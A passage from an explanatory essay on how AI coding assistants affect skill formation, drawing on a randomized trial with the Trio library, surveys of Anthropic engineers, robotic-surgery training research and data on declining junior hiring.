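The pilots and endoscopists had learned their work before they got their tools, but people who start with the tool may never learn the work. Bainbridge worried more about this later generation than about the first operators. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a small version of the problem on programmers. They did the research through Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so their main result runs against the company's commercial interest.

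### Two tasks and a quiz

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Everyone got written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. Both groups then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

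In the first task, a timer had to print a message every second while other functions ran. Trio runs functions side by side in an object called a nursery. Here is an invented example of a mistake that beginners make with it:

```
nursery.start_soon(timer())     stops with an error
nursery.start_soon(timer)       works
```

If a programmer adds brackets after the function's name, Python calls the function first and passes the result to Trio, which rejects it. Without the brackets, Trio receives the function and runs it. A programmer who gets the error has to work out this difference, while one who asks the assistant for the code probably never sees the error. Counting errors of all kinds, the typical programmer without the assistant ran into three during the tasks, and the typical programmer with it ran into one.

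Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that programmers who learned a new library with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The measured gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code, an ability that reviewers also need.

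The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time on the second. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant saved much more time because people without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone syntax hints for the main trial. Programmers don't get such hints in real work, so the main trial probably understates the time that AI saves.

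More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them "mostly junior". The group without the assistant scored higher at every level of experience, so the loss isn't confined to beginners and may affect anyone learning something new.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with the assistant into six groups:

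| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
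| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%, so half of the group accounts for the whole gap. The people who asked only about concepts learned as much as the programmers without AI in about the same time (22 minutes, compared with about 23).

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Better programmers may ask better questions, in which case telling everyone to ask about concepts would help less than the table suggests. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code. In *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani similarly advises forming a guess about the solution before prompting and trying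 to predict what might fail.

A company that wants its beginners to practise without AI may also have trouble enforcing that rule. In the first two pilots, about 35% and 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

### One hour and several years

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure whether the programmers without AI would still remember Trio a month later, or whether those with AI would learn it over several projects. The call-centre results suggest that people can learn while using AI, since new staff who had used the tool for months worked faster even when it was down. But those staff read every customer's message and chose every reply, while the 12 programmers with the lowest scores were less involved in their work.

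The trial used a chat assistant, which answers only what the user asks. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which can do the whole task, to reduce learning further. They also did not compare the assistant with a human helper, and a colleague who wrote the code for a beginner might have harmed learning as much.

A longer trial could randomly assign new employees to different rules about AI use for a year, then ask everyone to find the same planted errors. It would need about 115 people in each group to detect an effect half as large as the one in the one-hour trial. Few employers hire that many beginners for the same job at once.

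### Engineers who supervise Claude

Most of the evidence over longer periods is self-reported. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so they were supervising Claude on much of the rest.

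Some engineers worried about what the study calls the "paradox of supervision", in which relying on Claude may erode the coding skills needed to supervise it. One engineer explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading documents and code that don't help solve it but do build a picture of how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer never builds that picture. A senior engineer felt safe using AI because years of doing the work "the hard way" had taught them what a right answer looks like, but expected that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep learning.

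Others disagreed. One admitted to losing skill as a software engineer but said it could come back if needed. AccComp's accountants did recover their skills, but they needed about two years and a good supply of old cases. Another engineer compared the change to higher-level programming languages taking over basic operations, and preferred to think about what the code makes possible. A third made a similar comparison but saw a downside, because most engineers lost their deep understanding of how programs handle memory.

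The interviews show what these engineers fear or accept, but nobody tested their ability. The answers were not anonymous, and the volunteers may have held stronger opinions than their colleagues. Anthropic's staff also write software with their own company's tools, so they may differ from programmers elsewhere.

AI is also changing how juniors learn from seniors. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study based on interviews about junior developers, found that questions about how to write something had disappeared in 12 of 13 accounts. Juniors still asked seniors about project conventions, business rules and the overall design, which a model cannot know from public text. This division of labour is sensible, but simple questions also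 help seniors notice misunderstandings. Xerox's telephone operators lost similar lessons when technicians stopped phoning in.

People can also learn from the work that AI makes possible. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. Some learned new abilities from AI while writing down their own tacit knowledge to guide it.

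### How much a supervisor has to know

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures what users' knowledge adds in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and rated how well the user knew the subject of the task, regardless of programming ability. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they told the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce and caught the case it mishandled.

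A session counted as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of these troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. All of these comparisons are between similar tasks of similar value.

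Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. This is encouraging for the freight company, whose reviewers would need a sound grasp of damage claims but not twenty years of experience. People in other occupations did nearly as well as software professionals in sessions that produced code (29% against 34%).

The model tends to classify users who check results carefully as experts, and these users also leave more evidence of success, so part of the link between expertise and success may come from the method. For reviewers, the more serious weakness is that a fault neither the tests nor the user noticed still counts as a success. The study shows that knowledgeable people get more out of an agent, but it doesn't measure how many of the agent's hidden errors they catch.

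### Surgical trainees and the robot

Surgical trainees lost hands-on practice to a machine years before programmers did. In open surgery, the surgeon needs extra hands, so trainees help from the start and do more as they improve. In robotic surgery, one surgeon controls the camera and the instruments from a console, and the trainee can do little but watch.

Matt Beane, who studies how people work with new technology, spent two years researching surgical training and found that the usual methods worked well in open surgery but badly with robots. He writes in *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) that he observed 94 operations at five hospitals, totaling 478 hours. He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 other teaching hospitals and trainees whom those surgeons considered either high-performing or average. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that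 trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice" on the robot.

A minority became competent anyway. Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) describes how they did it:

- They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training.
- They rehearsed on simulators and watched recordings, when their teachers valued time in the operating room.
- They found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

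All of this went against the profession's norms or the hospital's policy, and training that works only for people who do that will produce few surgeons. The last practice may also have put patients at risk. Learning this way depended on the trainee's own initiative, as it did among the programmers who questioned the assistant.

A coding agent can have the same effect on a software team. Just as a surgeon with a robot no longer needs a trainee's help, a senior engineer with an agent no longer needs a junior to write routine code. This can harm beginners' education even if nobody intends it.

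### Fewer people starting out

An employer that no longer needs beginners' help may hire fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of the tasks a language model could help with, which they call exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were now 89 instead of the 110 that equal growth would have produced:

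89 / 110 = 0.81, or 19% fewer

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall for young workers came from reduced hiring, since they left exposed jobs no more often than before. Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effect may show up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the relative decline in young workers' employment. Their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth, but the gap shrank to 9 points when the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, although they went on to fall well below their earlier level. For 2022 to 2024, a national survey showed a gap of about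 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), they used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared. The two are hard to separate because the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports a correlation of 0.77. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted the decline. The disagreement seems to come from the data, and nobody has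 resolved it.

The cause matters less for the supply of reviewers than for economic policy, because either one leaves fewer people learning the work. Remote work may do this partly by cutting off the kind of contact that taught the new Xerox operator. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune (2026) that when senior people stay at home, the junior ones don't come in either. If lost contact is part of the problem, employers could repair some of the damage by scheduling office days around training, whatever the effect of AI.

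The effects of fewer hires and poorer learning would multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the freight company hires 20 beginners a year, and half of them stay for five years and become able to review claims. That gives it 10 new reviewers a year. If it hires 19% fewer beginners, it gets 16 beginners and eventually 8 reviewers. If half of those 8 have learned too little to do the job, it gets 4. The company would notice nothing for five years, because beginners hired earlier would still be becoming reviewers.

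### If better models need fewer reviewers

Four new reviewers a year may be enough if the agent improves, which is the strongest reply to the worry about supply. There is some evidence for it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Programmers have also handed over some of their work before. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand, and higher-level languages now do much of this for them.

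The comparison with memory management is limited, though, because a programming language handles memory by fixed rules that a programmer can learn once, while an agent interprets requests in ordinary language and can misread them in a new way each time. The reply therefore depends on agents becoming reliable at working out what people mean, as well as at carrying it out.

It also assumes that fewer reviewers, with no greater competence, can handle the remaining errors. If a better agent removes the easy errors, as in the freight company's arithmetic, the ones left are harder to find. The company might then need 4 reviewers instead of 10, but all 4 would have to be skilled. And if the error rate halves while the company handles four times as many claims, the reviewers receive twice as many wrong letters.

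The company also has to guess now how good the agents will be in five years, when the beginners it hires this year become reviewers. Training too many people wastes some salaries, but if it trains too few, it can't correct the mistake quickly, and Meta's rule that a person must approve changes to live systems would be of little use because the approvers couldn't judge the changes.

Somebody also has to decide when review is no longer necessary. Epoch AI could hand over its basic charts because its staff knew what a good chart looked like. Anthropic suggests that one sign would be users' expertise making less difference to the results, because the models were supplying the judgment themselves. In the sessions up to April 2026, experts still reached a verified success about twice as often as novices.
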